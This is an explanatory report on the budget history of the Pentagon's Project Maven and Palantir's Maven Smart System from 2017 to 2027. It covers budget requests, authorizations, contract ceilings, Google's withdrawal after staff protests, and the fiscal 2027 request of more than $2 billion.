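# Project Maven's budget and the Maven Smart System contracts, 2017 to 2026

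## What Project Maven is and how to read the sums attached to it

Project Maven is a program that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025) began in April 2017. Its purpose was to apply machine learning, meaning software that learns to recognize patterns from examples, to intelligence data, starting with drone video. The Maven Smart System, or MSS, is a software platform that grew out of the program and is made by the data-analytics company Palantir. Commanders and analysts across the US military use it to combine many streams of data on one map, find targets and plan strikes.

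Officials and journalists often call both the government program and the company's product "Maven", so a figure for Maven may describe either one. The figure may also be a budget request that Congress has not yet acted on, a sum that Congress has granted, the upper limit of a contract, or the value of an order that the Pentagon has placed. These amounts can differ greatly.

### From drone video to targeting software

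During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military had more cameras in the air than analysts to watch the footage, and some of it went unseen. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, responded on 26 April 2017 with a memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. That team ran the program at first, and Maven appears in budget documents under the team's name. The memo limited the team's first task to video from tactical drones and medium-altitude aircraft in the campaign against the Islamic State. Algorithms would detect and classify objects in the footage and alert an analyst. The team had to organize the labeling of data, buy or write the algorithms, find the computing power, and fit the results into existing military programs in 90-day sprints.

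From the start, the program had to pay for several things besides algorithms. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the team, described them at a 2017 conference, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. A commercial firm would help government staff label the data, the Pentagon was buying graphics processors for training, and a competition would select the algorithm developers. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor said. The team began with 38 classes of objects and hoped that each analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Google, an early commercial partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested.

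MSS does more than label video. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The platform collects drone and satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and a human analyst checks the label. The user can then select the target and compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can also order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Analysts can use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to query the data in plain English and help work out possible courses of action.

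Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the sequence in public in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Stanley said the work had previously taken eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Exercises in 2023 and 2024 provide some evidence that the software saves labor. CSIS reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people with MSS matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. This evidence comes from exercises, however, and it doesn't measure what the software cost.

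A senior Pentagon official told a conference that MSS had grown from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, and linked the jump to the war with Iran, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Its uses have also spread to logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. A larger licensing arrangement for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October 2026, as Vincent (2026) described in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Licensing is the main reason the costs of MSS differ from those of the original Project Maven. The original project paid for the labeled data, models and computing needed to build the technology, while spending on MSS largely buys access to a commercial product, so the bill can rise with the number of users even if the technology doesn't change.

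Sources draw the line between Project Maven and the Maven Smart System (MSS) differently. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) treats MSS as part of Project Maven. CSIS uses "Maven" for the current government program, which still includes work other than MSS, such as the models that automatically recognize targets and feed their detections into MSS. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) calls Project Maven "now-defunct". A budget figure for "Maven" can therefore include computer-vision work that Palantir's licenses do not cover.

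Responsibility for Project Maven has moved too. Robert Work placed it under the under secretary of defense for intelligence. In 2022 the Pentagon shifted most of it to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery, and gave part of it to the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to CSIS, the CDAO then paid for the MSS licenses while the NGA produced the computer-vision models. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the CDAO to take over all oversight of MSS. Because of these moves, money will appear in or disappear from a single agency's budget when only the office in charge has changed.

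### The path of a defense dollar

All US budget figures are for fiscal years, which begin on 1 October and are named for the calendar year in which they end. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

The military services and defense agencies draw up five-year projections, senior officials review them, and the comptroller turns the result into the Pentagon's part of the president's annual *budget request*. *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* (McGarry, 2022) describes the process in detail. The request is a proposal to Congress and makes no money available. It can also rely on more than one kind of law. Of the $1.45 trillion that the administration requested for the Pentagon for fiscal 2027, $350 billion was mandatory spending, according to the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress. Mandatory spending generally falls outside the yearly appropriations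 process, which normally provides nearly all defense money.

Congress answers the request in two separate laws. The *authorization* comes in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law, which approves programs and recommends sums for them but provides no money. A headline that Congress has "authorized" millions for a program is therefore easy to misread as meaning that Congress has provided the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act calls it a fairly reliable indicator of what Congress will later appropriate, but the later law sets the actual sums.

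Congress provides the money itself through an *appropriation* act, which gives an agency budget authority, the legal power to commit a given sum to a given purpose, according to the Congressional Budget Office's guide to budget terms. If Congress has not passed the regular acts by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically keeps funding at the previous year's level. An enacted figure may still change, because the Pentagon can move money between purposes during the year, within limits, if it notifies Congress or obtains prior approval.

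The Pentagon incurs an *obligation* when it makes a legally binding commitment, such as placing an order with a company. Appropriated money expires if an agency does not obligate it in time. The final step is the *outlay*, the government's cash payment of what it owes. Only outlays measure money that has left the Treasury. They are also the hardest of these figures to connect with one software program, because public budget tables usually show what the Pentagon requested and what Congress enacted.

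### Three accounts for one program

A single program can draw on several appropriations at once. For software, the Pentagon mainly uses research and development, procurement, and operation and maintenance. The Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations (2018), an expert group that examined defense purchasing, explained that the purpose of each task determines which account must pay for it. Writing new code may count as research and development, buying licenses to deploy a finished system as procurement, and keeping it running as operation and maintenance. The Pentagon has two years to obligate research money, three years for procurement money and normally one year for operation and maintenance money.

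Defense officials call this the "color of money", and it can delay a working system. The panel described an Air Force contract-writing program that finished its prototype almost two years early and needed user licenses sooner than planned. Officials found spare money in other programs, but none of it was procurement money, so they could not spend it on licenses. They estimated that waiting could cost about $7 million.

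Congress controls research and procurement money program by program, but it controls operation and maintenance money at a higher level, without tying it to particular programs. A program's running costs may therefore not appear under its own name. Two totals for Maven's budget in the same year can differ and both be correct, because one may include only the research line while the other adds procurement and whatever operating money the documents disclose.

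Readers can also misread the research line. Pentagon planners sort resources into *program elements*, each with a code. In 0602709A, the code for night-vision technology, 06 stands for research and development, 02 for applied research, 709 for the particular element and A for the Army. Some elements are narrow and others cover a whole field of activity. The total for a broad element overstates the budget of any one program in it, so the reader has to look for the project within the element.

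### What a contract ceiling means

The figures that companies and news reports give for MSS mostly come from contracts. Palantir supplies MSS under an *indefinite-delivery contract*. The Pentagon uses this type of contract when it knows what kind of goods or services it will need but cannot predict how much or when. The contract fixes the terms, the period, a minimum and a maximum, called the *ceiling*.

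Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.504 Indefinite-quantity contracts*, the government must buy the stated minimum, which officials should not set above what they are fairly certain to order. The company must deliver anything the government orders up to the ceiling, but the government can stop ordering once it has bought the minimum. The ceiling is an estimate of possible demand, which officials base on market research, earlier contracts or surveys of likely users.

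The government funds and orders each requirement through a separate task or delivery order, which must stay within the ceiling and other terms of the main contract, according to the *Contracting Cone* from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), the Pentagon's school for purchasing staff. DAU also warns that giving such a contract to one vendor can deepen dependence on that vendor and weaken competition later. Above $150 million, the head of the agency must justify the choice of a single vendor in writing.

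The parties can change a contract by a *modification*, which may raise the ceiling without buying anything. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's MSS contract to nearly $1.3 billion. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* reported an Army official's explanation that the Army wanted the groundwork in place for future demand, so that it could obtain licenses faster. "No acquisition decisions have been made," the official added. The increase reflected how much the Pentagon thought it might want, and the $1.3 billion was not yet revenue for Palantir or a cost to the taxpayer.

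A contract's ceiling, the orders placed under it and the money paid can differ widely. Suppose the Pentagon signs a five-year contract with a software firm, with a ceiling of $100 million. Two years later, it has placed orders for $30 million and paid $20 million.

- How much can the Pentagon order under the contract as it stands? $100 million.
- How much has it committed itself to buy? $30 million.
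- How much has the firm received? $20 million.

The Pentagon still owes $10 million on its orders, provided the firm delivers. It does not owe the $70 million of the ceiling that it has not ordered, and Congress may never have appropriated that money. If a modification raises the ceiling to $250 million, the headline figure more than doubles, but orders and payments do not change. Dividing the ceiling by five does not give annual spending, because orders may bunch in one year or never come. If the Pentagon drew $12 million of the orders from research money and $18 million from operation and maintenance, a search of the research budget alone would find only $12 million.

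### Programs of record

The term *program of record* recurs in the history of Maven. CSIS defines it as a formally approved acquisition program that the Pentagon records in its budget. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the status gives a program its own funding line and a place in the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's five-year plan. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the services tend not to organize training and maintenance for a system until it has this status.

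According to Palantir, the NGA's Maven became a program of record in 2023. In a March 2026 memo, Feinberg ordered the same step for MSS, which is a different Maven, by the end of that September. Becoming a program of record makes future money more likely and easier to trace, but Congress still has to appropriate it. The five-year plan is a projection, and its detailed data remain classified, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the plan notes.

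## The first budgets and Google's contract, 2017 to 2019

Project Maven had no budget line under its own name until fiscal 2020. Before that, the Pentagon funded the program through broader lines, and estimates of the total vary widely. Published figures for fiscal 2018 alone range from $16 million to more than $100 million. Google's own staff also gave several different values for the company's contract.

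### Fiscal 2017 and 2018

Accounts of Maven's beginnings usually give it a first budget of $70 million, but that figure is hard to match to a budget line or fiscal year. Fiscal 2017 was more than half over when Bob Work set up the program. The research line that later held Maven contained no money that year, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), so any start-up money came from elsewhere in the budget. The $70 million may describe the first twelve months of work, which fell in two fiscal years.

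The Pentagon requested $18.992 million in fiscal 2018 for Intelligence Capabilities and Innovation, a new budget line that later included Maven. This was probably not Maven's first budget request. The line's description, dated May 2017, covers signals intelligence, biometrics, clandestine operations and much else, but does not mention Maven. The money came from an older line for cyber intelligence. Pentagon planners also expected the new line to stay near $20 million a year through fiscal 2022, which is an odd forecast if they meant it to fund a fast-growing AI program. They amended the wider fiscal 2018 request several times in 2017 but left this line unchanged, according to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2018).

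Cassano (2018), in *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA*, reported that the fiscal 2018 defense policy act allocated $16 million to Maven in a line for rapid prototyping. This sum was separate from the $18.992 million request, which was in a different budget line. The act authorized the $16 million but did not appropriate it.

In the spring of 2018, *Summary of Drone Spending in the FY 2019 Defense Budget Request* (Gettinger, 2018) put Maven at $60 million for fiscal 2018 and assigned it to the intelligence line. The official table published two months earlier lists only $18.992 million on that line. Gettinger's comparisons generally use budget requests rather than final appropriations, so the $60 million may include Maven money from other lines, but the summary gives no breakdown.

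According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), the Pentagon "allocated" an extra $100 million to Maven a month after news of Google's contract broke, which would be April 2018. "Allocated" could mean either that Congress had appropriated the money for Maven or that the Pentagon had moved it from other programs.

None of these figures can substitute for the final fiscal 2018 appropriation. The Pentagon's February 2018 table could not include that amount because Congress was still funding the government through a continuing resolution. Congress normally lists the amount for each research line in the explanatory statement that accompanies an appropriations act. Even that amount might not show how much went to Maven, because the line also funded other work.

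### Fiscal 2019

For fiscal 2019 the Pentagon requested $109.529 million for the intelligence line, more than five times the previous year's request. Gettinger and the trade publication Inside Defense treated the whole sum, rounded down to $109 million, as the request for Maven. But in August 2018 the new defense policy law authorized $93.1 million for the program, and Cassano wrote that this fully funded the request.

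Both accounts can be right if the budget line also paid for something else. The $16.4 million gap between them is close to the $19.4 million that planners had expected the line to need in fiscal 2019 before Maven was added. Most likely, the Pentagon requested about $93 million for Maven itself and Congress approved all of it. Treating $109 million as the request for Maven and $93.1 million as the result would suggest a 15% cut that probably never happened.

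Maven's $93.1 million was about 5.8 times the previous year's $16 million, an increase of roughly 480% rather than the 580% given in the summary of Cassano's article. The comparison also leaves out the $100 million that the Pentagon had reportedly added in between.

Inside Defense reported that the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee proposed adding $150 million to the $109 million request, while the House Appropriations Committee proposed adding $80 million. These increases would have brought the budget line to about $259 million and $189 million, respectively. The two chambers still had to agree on one bill, so neither proposal establishes what Maven received.

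The Pentagon gave Maven its own budget line in fiscal 2020. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows zeros in that line for fiscal 2018 and 2019 because the money had been in another line. Someone who looked up the program by name could wrongly conclude that it had cost nothing in those two years.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Type of figure | What it covers | Source |
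|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $70 million | Unclear | Maven's start | Commonly quoted |
| 2018 | $18.992 million | Budget request | Intelligence line, Maven not named | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 2018 | $16 million | Authorization | Maven, in a prototyping line | Cassano |
| 2018 | $60 million | Unclear, probably a request | Maven | Gettinger |
| 2018 | $100 million extra | Reported allocation | Maven | The Intercept |
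| 2019 | $109.529 million | Budget request | Intelligence line, mostly Maven | Department of Defense |
| 2019 | $93.1 million | Authorization | Maven | Cassano |
| 2019 | $150 million extra | Senate subcommittee proposal | Added to the $109 million request | Inside Defense |
| 2019 | $80 million extra | House committee proposal | Added to the $109 million request | Inside Defense |

In June 2018 the Pentagon asked to shift $70 million from other programs to set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a separate office, Cassano reported. This $70 million is unrelated to Maven's budget.

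### What Google's contract was worth

Google signed up for Maven in September 2017. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, was trying to break into government sales, where Amazon was already a competitor. The public learned of the deal only in March 2018. The Intercept (2018) reported that month that Google had no direct contract with the Pentagon and worked through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia. Defense Daily later called Google the prime contractor, but Google's own sales staff described the deal as made through a partner.

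After the news broke, Greene told employees at a company meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million. In internal emails from September 2017, which The Intercept obtained, Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team gave colleagues larger figures: "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months." She added, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year."

Part of the difference is that the $25–30 million was the value of the whole deal, and Google's share was $15 million, or between 50% and 60%. The rest presumably went to ECS and any other participants.

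Greene's $9 million figure is harder to explain. She may have been giving roughly the first year's value, since $15 million spread evenly over 18 months is $10 million a year. She could also have been counting only what the Pentagon had ordered by then, or she may have understated the deal. Google did not publish a breakdown that would show which explanation is right.

The $250 million was a forecast, which The Intercept read as a prediction of Google's own revenue. By the following year it was describing the potential for "a $250 million annual contract". But Black wrote about what was "budgeted" as the program grew, which fits the Pentagon's total spending on Maven at least as well. Later budgets support that reading. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2020) lists requests of about $250 million for the entire program in both fiscal 2020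 and fiscal 2021. Google would have needed nearly all of Maven's money to earn that much, so the $250 million does not belong with the $9 million and the $15 million as a third value for the same contract.

Google's managers had reasons to want the Maven contract beyond the money it paid. Black described the competition as a five-month race among the leading AI companies and told colleagues that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification for cloud services, which Black called "priceless". Black also linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to commercial cloud services. The Intercept took this as a reference to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a planned contract worth $10 billion over ten years, compared with $15 million for Google's Maven work.

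### The protest and the decision to leave

In the same emails, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned that journalists would seize on any hint that the company was building AI weapons. Black replied that the story would come out sooner or later and suggested that Google release it on its own terms. But the contract stayed secret, and it barred either partner from issuing a press release without the other's consent.

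When the news broke in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and stay out of "warfare technology". They argued that the work put Google's reputation at risk and conflicted with its values, according to The Intercept (2019). About a dozen resigned. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) covered the departures in May. Cassano reported that many of those who left thought people, not computers, should classify drone images, because a classification could lead to a lethal strike. Others opposed any work for the Pentagon.

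Google's leaders answered that the software had a limited function. A spokesperson said it "flags images for human review" (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*). The company also said its work was not meant for lethal purposes, and pointed out that it had long supplied technology to government agencies.

The Pentagon justified Maven by pointing to the enormous amount of data the military held. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped lead the project, told an industry gathering that the aim was to turn that data into usable intelligence, Air University reported.

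Neither side disputed that a person would check the software's results, but they disagreed about whether helping that person find a truck or a building was already part of a strike. The Pentagon's budget papers gave the protesters some support. In February 2019 the Office of the Secretary of Defense listed among Maven's measures of success a clearer intelligence picture "to increase the lethality by enabling faster and better decision making". This shows that officials valued the intelligence partly for its use in combat, though not that Google's code ever chose a target.

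On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. The March date fits an 18-month deal signed in September 2017. *Reports* (2018), a Phys.org news item, gives the end of 2019 instead, which doesn't fit. The petitioners had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google agreed only to let it expire nine months later. Black's $15 million is the agreed price, and Google may have collected a different amount.

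Google remained open to other military work. Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email around the time the contract expired that the company was still exploring projects in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care. By 2026 Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against that deal, according to Fortune (2026), but this time the company's leaders did not back down.

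### Did the exit cost Maven money?

Neither the protest at Google nor the company's withdrawal appears to have reduced Maven's funding. Senate appropriators proposed adding $150 million and House appropriators proposed adding $80 million while Pentagon officials were still debating how to proceed without Google. In August, Congress authorized what was probably the full request.

Google's small share of the program helps explain why. Its part of the contract was worth about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of the $93.1 million Congress authorized for Maven in fiscal 2019. Google was also one of several technology companies in the program, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD*, and more than 100 companies had attended the gathering where Shanahan spoke. The Pentagon lost a prominent supplier but still had the money and many other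 firms it could approach.

The protest did not necessarily cause the increases. The same defense policy law included $15 million for Air Force and Army AI research that the Pentagon had not requested, which suggests that Congress wanted more military AI in general. It is also impossible to tell from budget figures whether the change of supplier delayed the work or made the algorithms worse.

### Who took over the work

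The best evidence about the handover is Walker's email, which The Intercept obtained. Walker wrote that another, unnamed technology company would take over, and that Google had reviewed and approved the arrangement under its own ethics process. The new company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, without Google's specialized AI tools. Google may therefore have kept earning something from Maven after its contract ended, though Walker didn't explain how Google would be paid.

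Reporters have named three companies as possible successors to Google on Maven. Later in March 2019, The Intercept (2019) wrote that Maven was "now linked to" Anduril Industries, a defense start-up. Defense Daily, citing other published reports, named Palantir, which later won the large Maven Smart System contracts. Cassano had raised Booz Allen Hamilton only as a possibility; the consulting firm had a new Pentagon AI contract worth $885 million over five years. None of these reports proves that a single company inherited Google's contract. The Pentagon may have divided the work, and Amazon's cloud business was already handling some of Maven's computing in 2017.

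In December 2018, Lisa Hershman, the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, exempted Maven's "infrastructure, technical, and program information" from release under the public-records law. Hershman argued in *Statement of the Basis for the Determination by the Chief Management Officer* (2018) that the information would expose what important military systems could and could not do. The Intercept, which was seeking records on Google's role, objected that the exemption let officials refuse requests without examining each document. Much of what the public knows about the price of Google's work still comes from leaked emails.

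## The program's budget from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2027

For a few years after Google left, Project Maven had its own line in the Pentagon's public budget requests. In 2022, the Pentagon divided the program, and most of it went to an agency with a classified budget. Public figures returned in 2026, when the Pentagon asked Congress for a much larger sum, more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027, for the Maven Smart System (MSS) and related work.

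### Two requests for about $250 million

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* (2019) lists a fiscal 2020 request of $221.235 million for research and development, $20.825 million for operation and maintenance, and $8.206 million for procurement. The total, $250.266 million, was well over twice what Congress had authorized for Maven the year before.

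Officials wrote that they had raised the budget in all three accounts to build AI infrastructure that could serve purposes beyond imagery. Maven was already expanding from drone video into captured enemy material, sound recordings, infrared satellite data and publicly available information.

A year later, the Pentagon requested $250.107 million in one new budget line, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Teams* (2020). This looks like a 13% increase from the $221 million in research money for 2020. Officials presented it as an increase and attributed it to "the Department's realization of the importance of AI".

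The apparent rise of $28.9 million disappears once Maven's operating and procurement accounts are counted. The 2020 request listed these separately, at a total of $29.0 million, but the 2021 request lists no funding for Maven outside the new line. That line was part of a software pilot scheme in which a single account could pay for development, purchases and upkeep, which removed the "color of money" problem. If the new line absorbed those two accounts, the total request fell by $159,000.

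Officials mentioned only a transfer from another category of research money and didn't say that the new line had absorbed the other accounts. But absorption is by far the most likely explanation, because the amounts match closely and the Pentagon's planned funding for Maven was flat between the two years.

Defense Daily reported that the military had Maven's video software at 40 sites by early 2020, up from the 10 that the Congressional Research Service had counted in April 2018. Richard Shultz of Tufts University and General Richard Clarke, the head of US Special Operations Command, wrote in a paper cited by Defense Daily that only about half of the software's first detections were accurate. Special operations teams still saw potential in the tools.

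### Forecasts that missed

The same documents contain the Pentagon's forecasts for later years, which were poor. In February 2019, planners expected Maven's research budget to drop to $45.261 million in fiscal 2021 and stay near that level through 2024. A year later, they requested more than five times as much for 2021. Including the $5 million they had forecast in operating money, the 2019 forecast for that year was about $50 million, a fifth of the request.

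The next set of forecasts again showed a drop, but two years later than before. Planners now expected to need $252.176 million in 2022 and then about $120 million a year from 2023 to 2025. Defense Daily presumed that costs would fall as the military services began to field Maven's tools themselves. That would make sense for a project that builds algorithms and hands them to others, but part of the cost would then move to the services' budgets.

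The new figures for 2023 and 2024 are each exactly $75 million higher than the old ones. Someone appears to have added a round sum to the previous plan rather than recalculating the program's cost. The figures for later years in these documents are therefore weak evidence of what the Pentagon seriously expected to spend, let alone what it actually spent.

### What Congress did with the requests

Congress funded Maven at $221 million in fiscal 2020, according to Defense Daily. That equals the full research request, but the figure doesn't show what happened to the $29 million in the other two accounts.

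The House wanted to cut the fiscal 2021 request by $50 million, or a fifth, while the Senate supported the whole amount. Negotiators for the two chambers sided with the Senate and authorized $250 million in the annual defense policy law. Defense Daily used "fund" for this authorization too, so its figure for 2020 could also be an authorization.

Some of Maven's cost could fall on other programs. The House Armed Services Committee wanted to give the Air Force an extra $10 million to modernize Gorgon Stare, a wide-area airborne camera system, partly to improve machine learning "in support of Project MAVEN". The negotiators dropped the increase, which would have appeared under airborne reconnaissance rather than Maven.

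### The split of 2022

In 2022 the Pentagon moved most of Maven from its intelligence under secretary to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), and part of it to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, linked the division to a wider push to test AI and apply it more effectively across the military. The division also suited the work, because the NGA's job is analyzing imagery, while the CDAO serves the whole Pentagon and was a better fit for software that commanders use to combine many kinds of data.

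A lack of new funding delayed the transfer of parts of Maven to the CDAO. Fiscal 2023 began on 1 October 2022 without a regular budget. Congress's stopgap law kept spending flat until mid-December and provided no money for new steps such as the transfer. Demarest reported that Margaret Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy chief, said in late October that the stopgap was "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition".

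The split also left the public record of Maven's costs incomplete, because the NGA's budget is classified. The government publishes one total for national intelligence and another for military intelligence, without breaking down either by agency. The public can therefore learn that the NGA runs a Maven program but not what it costs. The missing part is substantial, because the NGA took over the computer-vision models, which had taken up much of Maven's early effort.

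The CDAO's budget stayed largely public, but under names that do not mention Maven. One research line is called JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities, after Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services in one network (later renamed CJADC2, with "Combined" added for allies). The Pentagon requested $222.9 million for the line in fiscal 2025, according to *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*, a page on the budget and contract tracking site HigherGov. The money was for software to integrate data, applications for urgent targets and other work across the joint force. A search of the budget for "Maven" would miss any of this money that went to the program, though counting all of it would overstate Maven's cost.

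### The return to public view

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg issued the memo that made MSS a program of record under the CDAO. In testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee that May, Stanley (2026) described the MSS team as one of the CDAO's two flagship teams, along with the team that runs the War Data Platform.

In the budget documents that followed in April, the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027 for Mission Command Applications, the program that includes MSS licenses. It had planned to spend more than $103 million on the program in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. The request was about eight times the fiscal 2026 amount, an increase officials attributed to the change "from rapidly deployed product to program of record". The Pentagon takes many months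 to prepare a budget, so its leaders had probably decided on the money well before Feinberg signed the memo.

More than $1.5 billion of the request would expand access to MSS across the joint commands and the services. That exceeds the ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion that the Pentagon set in 2025 for Palantir's entire contract through 2029. Another $60 million would pay for a browser-based command center for troops with poor connections. That leaves roughly $400 million for the other things Mission Command Applications covers, including engineers who connect new data sources, cloud computing, and payments to other companies that build applications to run on MSS. Existing licenses presumably come out of this remainder too, because officials described the $1.5 billion as an increase. Most of the $2 billion depends on Palantir's product, but not all of it would go to Palantir.

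Officials have said little about what the $1.5 billion would buy. They tied it to a "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative", and a Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop more. They have not disclosed the number of new users, so outsiders cannot calculate a price per license.

The Pentagon also plans to request more than $1.9 billion a year from fiscal 2028 to 2031, which would take the five-year total above $9.5 billion. Maven's earlier forecasts are a reason for caution, because planners expected a steep fall in costs and kept pushing back its date. They now expect costs to stay high and steady, which may be more realistic for software that the Pentagon licenses year after year. Program-of-record status does not guarantee funding either. In 2020, the House Armed Services Committee complained that the Air Force had still not requested funds to modernize Gorgon Stare,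 a program of record since 2014.

The main public figures since fiscal 2020 are as follows.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Type of figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $250.266 million | Budget request, three accounts | Project Maven | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 2020 | $221 million | Reported as "funded" | Project Maven, probably research only | Defense Daily |
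| 2021 | $250.107 million | Budget request, one line | Project Maven | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 2021 | $250 million | Authorization | Project Maven | Defense Daily |
| 2022 | $252.176 million | Forecast made in 2020 | Project Maven | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 2025 | Over $103 million | Planned spending | Mission Command Applications | DefenseScoop |
| 2026 | Over $240 million | Planned spending | Mission Command Applications | DefenseScoop |
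| 2027 | Over $2 billion | Budget request | Mission Command Applications | DefenseScoop |
| 2028 to 2031 | Over $1.9 billion a year | Forecast made in 2026 | Mission Command Applications | DefenseScoop |

These rows do not form one series, because the later figures leave out whatever the NGA spends. The apparent fall of more than half between 2021 and 2025 is therefore misleading. The sharp increase in 2027 is a real increase in the amount requested, mostly for licenses.

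### The 2027 request in Congress

By the middle of November 2026, six weeks into fiscal 2027, Congress had not passed the Pentagon's regular appropriation. The House Appropriations Committee had approved its version on 24 June by 34 votes to 27 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). By August, three of the four committees that handle the defense budget had marked up the request (McDougall, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee, the last of the four, had yet to debate its draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), dated 15 November.

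Congress had also not passed the defense policy law by early September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). For a selection of major weapon systems, the House had proposed authorizing $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon requested, while the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed the requested amount. These figures do not show how either chamber treated MSS.

The overall totals also do not show whether MSS would get its $1.5 billion. Senate appropriators proposed $1,072.703 billion for the programs in their bill, $25 million below the request, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. But they added about $92 billion for munitions, drones, shipbuilding and other priorities, and apparently cut a similar amount from elsewhere in the request.

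Delay alone could greatly affect a program that is planned to grow eightfold. Under a stopgap law, Mission Command Applications would probably get about $240 million a year, as in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon could keep paying for MSS at roughly its current scale but would have to postpone most of the expansion, unless Congress made an exception or let it move money from other programs. A stopgap can last a full year, as it did for the US military for the first time in fiscal 2025, according to the Senate committee.

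### Maven's share of the Pentagon's AI budget

The Pentagon put AI and machine learning spending in its fiscal 2020 request at $927 million, and named the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and image recognition, Maven's field, as the main purposes. Maven's $250 million would have been about 27% of that total, or 24% counting only its research money. Maven was then one of the largest AI efforts the Pentagon had disclosed.

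For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon's total was $58.5 billion, about 63 times the fiscal 2020 figure. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) lists $2.3 billion of this, about 4%, for MSS and the Joint Fires Network combined. The latter is a related system for sharing targeting data among the services. Since 2020, Maven's budget appears to have grown about ninefold while its share of the total fell by more than half.

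The total has changed too much for that comparison to be fair. The 2027 figure includes command-and-control networks as well as AI, and $46 billion of it is for an "AI Arsenal", a multiyear program to build computing infrastructure. The Department of War's *Procurement, Defense-Wide* (2026) describes secure data centers at multiple sites, equipped with graphics processors and supercomputers. Of the rest, $6.8 billion would put AI into existing military systems and office work, and $2.2 billion would go to research. The $58.5 billion excludes most of the Pentagon's requested drone funding because the overview lists $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems separately.

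The AI Arsenal is also the least certain part of the total. The Pentagon requested it as mandatory spending, which depends on a separate law, and Senate appropriators objected to paying for lasting needs with "one-time infusions of cash". They noted that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its previous mandatory money almost a year after Congress provided it. The MSS money probably depends on the regular appropriation, since the overview does not label it as mandatory.

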